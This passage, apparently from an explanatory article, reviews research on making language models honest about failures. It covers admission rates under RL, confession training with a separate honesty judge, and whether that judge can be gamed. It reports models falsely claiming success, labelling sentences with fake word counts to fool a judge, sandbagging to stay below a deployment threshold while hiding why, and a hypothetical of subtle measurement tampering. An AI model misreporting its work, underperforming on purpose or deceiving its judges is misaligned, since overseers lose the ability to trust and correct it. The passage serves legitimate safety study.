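| 6 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B that differed only in how the computer rounded its calculations | 33–46% | 19–85% |

When a model didn't report a failure, it either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. False claims of success occurred in 9 to 28% of failures in the 20 Qwen runs, and in 2 to 59% in 19 runs of a larger Qwen model. These claims did not affect the reward, which depended only on whether the solution was correct.

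Training did not make the models steadily less honest. Across the 20 Qwen runs, the admission rate averaged 63%, compared with 68% at the start, and half the runs ended above the starting rate. Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviour the reward does not determine can drift in either direction.

They did find one way that training discourages honesty. A model admits failure in answers that are wrong, and training makes every part of a wrong answer less likely, including the admission. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. Larger tests did not show that shielding made the runs reliably more alike, so the effect doesn't explain the wide range of results.

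Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed answers worked better. It reduced the standard deviation of admission rates from 19 to 9 percentage points in the small Qwen model and from 28 to 9 in the larger one. In the larger model, false claims of success also fell from 27% to 14% of failures. The penalty somewhat lowered the small model's accuracy on the puzzles, but not the larger model's. In smaller tests, Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large variation.

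### A separate reward for confessing

The operator can also train the model directly to be honest. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 385 factual questions, each with one correct and one false answer already in the conversation. The model learned to say truthfully whether the answer it had apparently just given was correct. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained this way also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. But the operator has to know which answers are correct, and on hard tasks it often doesn't.

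OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that does without this knowledge:

1. The model answers a request, and the operator rewards the answer as usual.
2. A further message asks for a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
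3. A separate learned model, the judge, scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. The operator uses this score to train the confession, and never to raise or lower the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats therefore keeps the reward for cheating and can earn a second one by admitting it. This removes the reason to hide the cheating but leaves the reason to cheat. Compensated scoring similarly removes an agent's benefit from overstating its confidence, but the remaining reward there depends on whether the answer was right, while here it depends on the judge's opinion.

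In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences to mislead a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of all cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

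*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, the model was much more likely to name an instruction it had broken. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it rarely made false confessions even before training.

Results were worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit, and full confessions became rarer. In the online discussion of their post, Barak, Wu and colleagues agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why.

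All these figures come from the team that developed the method, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* raises the further concern that confession training could in principle make ordinary answers worse, because it changes the same weights that produce them. The method in that paper puts the honest behaviour in an add-on that the operator switches off while the model answers.

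### When the judge can be gamed

The judge of honesty is a learned model, so a system in training might learn to fool it just as it fools the judge of its answers. Barak and colleagues accept this but expect honesty to be the easier way to score. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time, so training on that reward favours the trick. But the model can easily show afterwards how the trick worked. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

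OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for both rewards. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. However, the violations were miscounted words, which a judge can easily check once someone points them out.

A reader's comment on the post gives an example where the same reasoning favours not confessing. Suppose the model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains what it did, there is a 5% chance that the judge will misunderstand and mark the confession as inaccurate.

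| Confession | Chance of full reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions only minor faults | 99.9% |
| Explains the tampering | 95% |

The reader suggested a bonus for the most serious fault that a model accurately confesses. In this example, a bonus of just over 5% of the normal reward would make the full confession worthwhile. If the judge understood only one explanation in five, the bonus would have to be about four times the normal reward. A bonus that large would give the model an incentive to invent serious faults if the judge sometimes believed them.

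Barak and colleagues replied that a model can rarely be sure what it will get away with, so confessing is usually safer. They were also working on giving the judge more computing time than the model it judges, and on a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. Both changes discourage omissions only if the judge can discover them. When a model reports in its confession that nothing went wrong, checking the confession can be as hard as checking the original answer.

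Another reader proposed auditing the model by giving it tasks with hidden opportunities to cheat that the operator already knows about. But the model might learn to confess only on tasks that look planted, much as the Baltimore generators performed only for their test.
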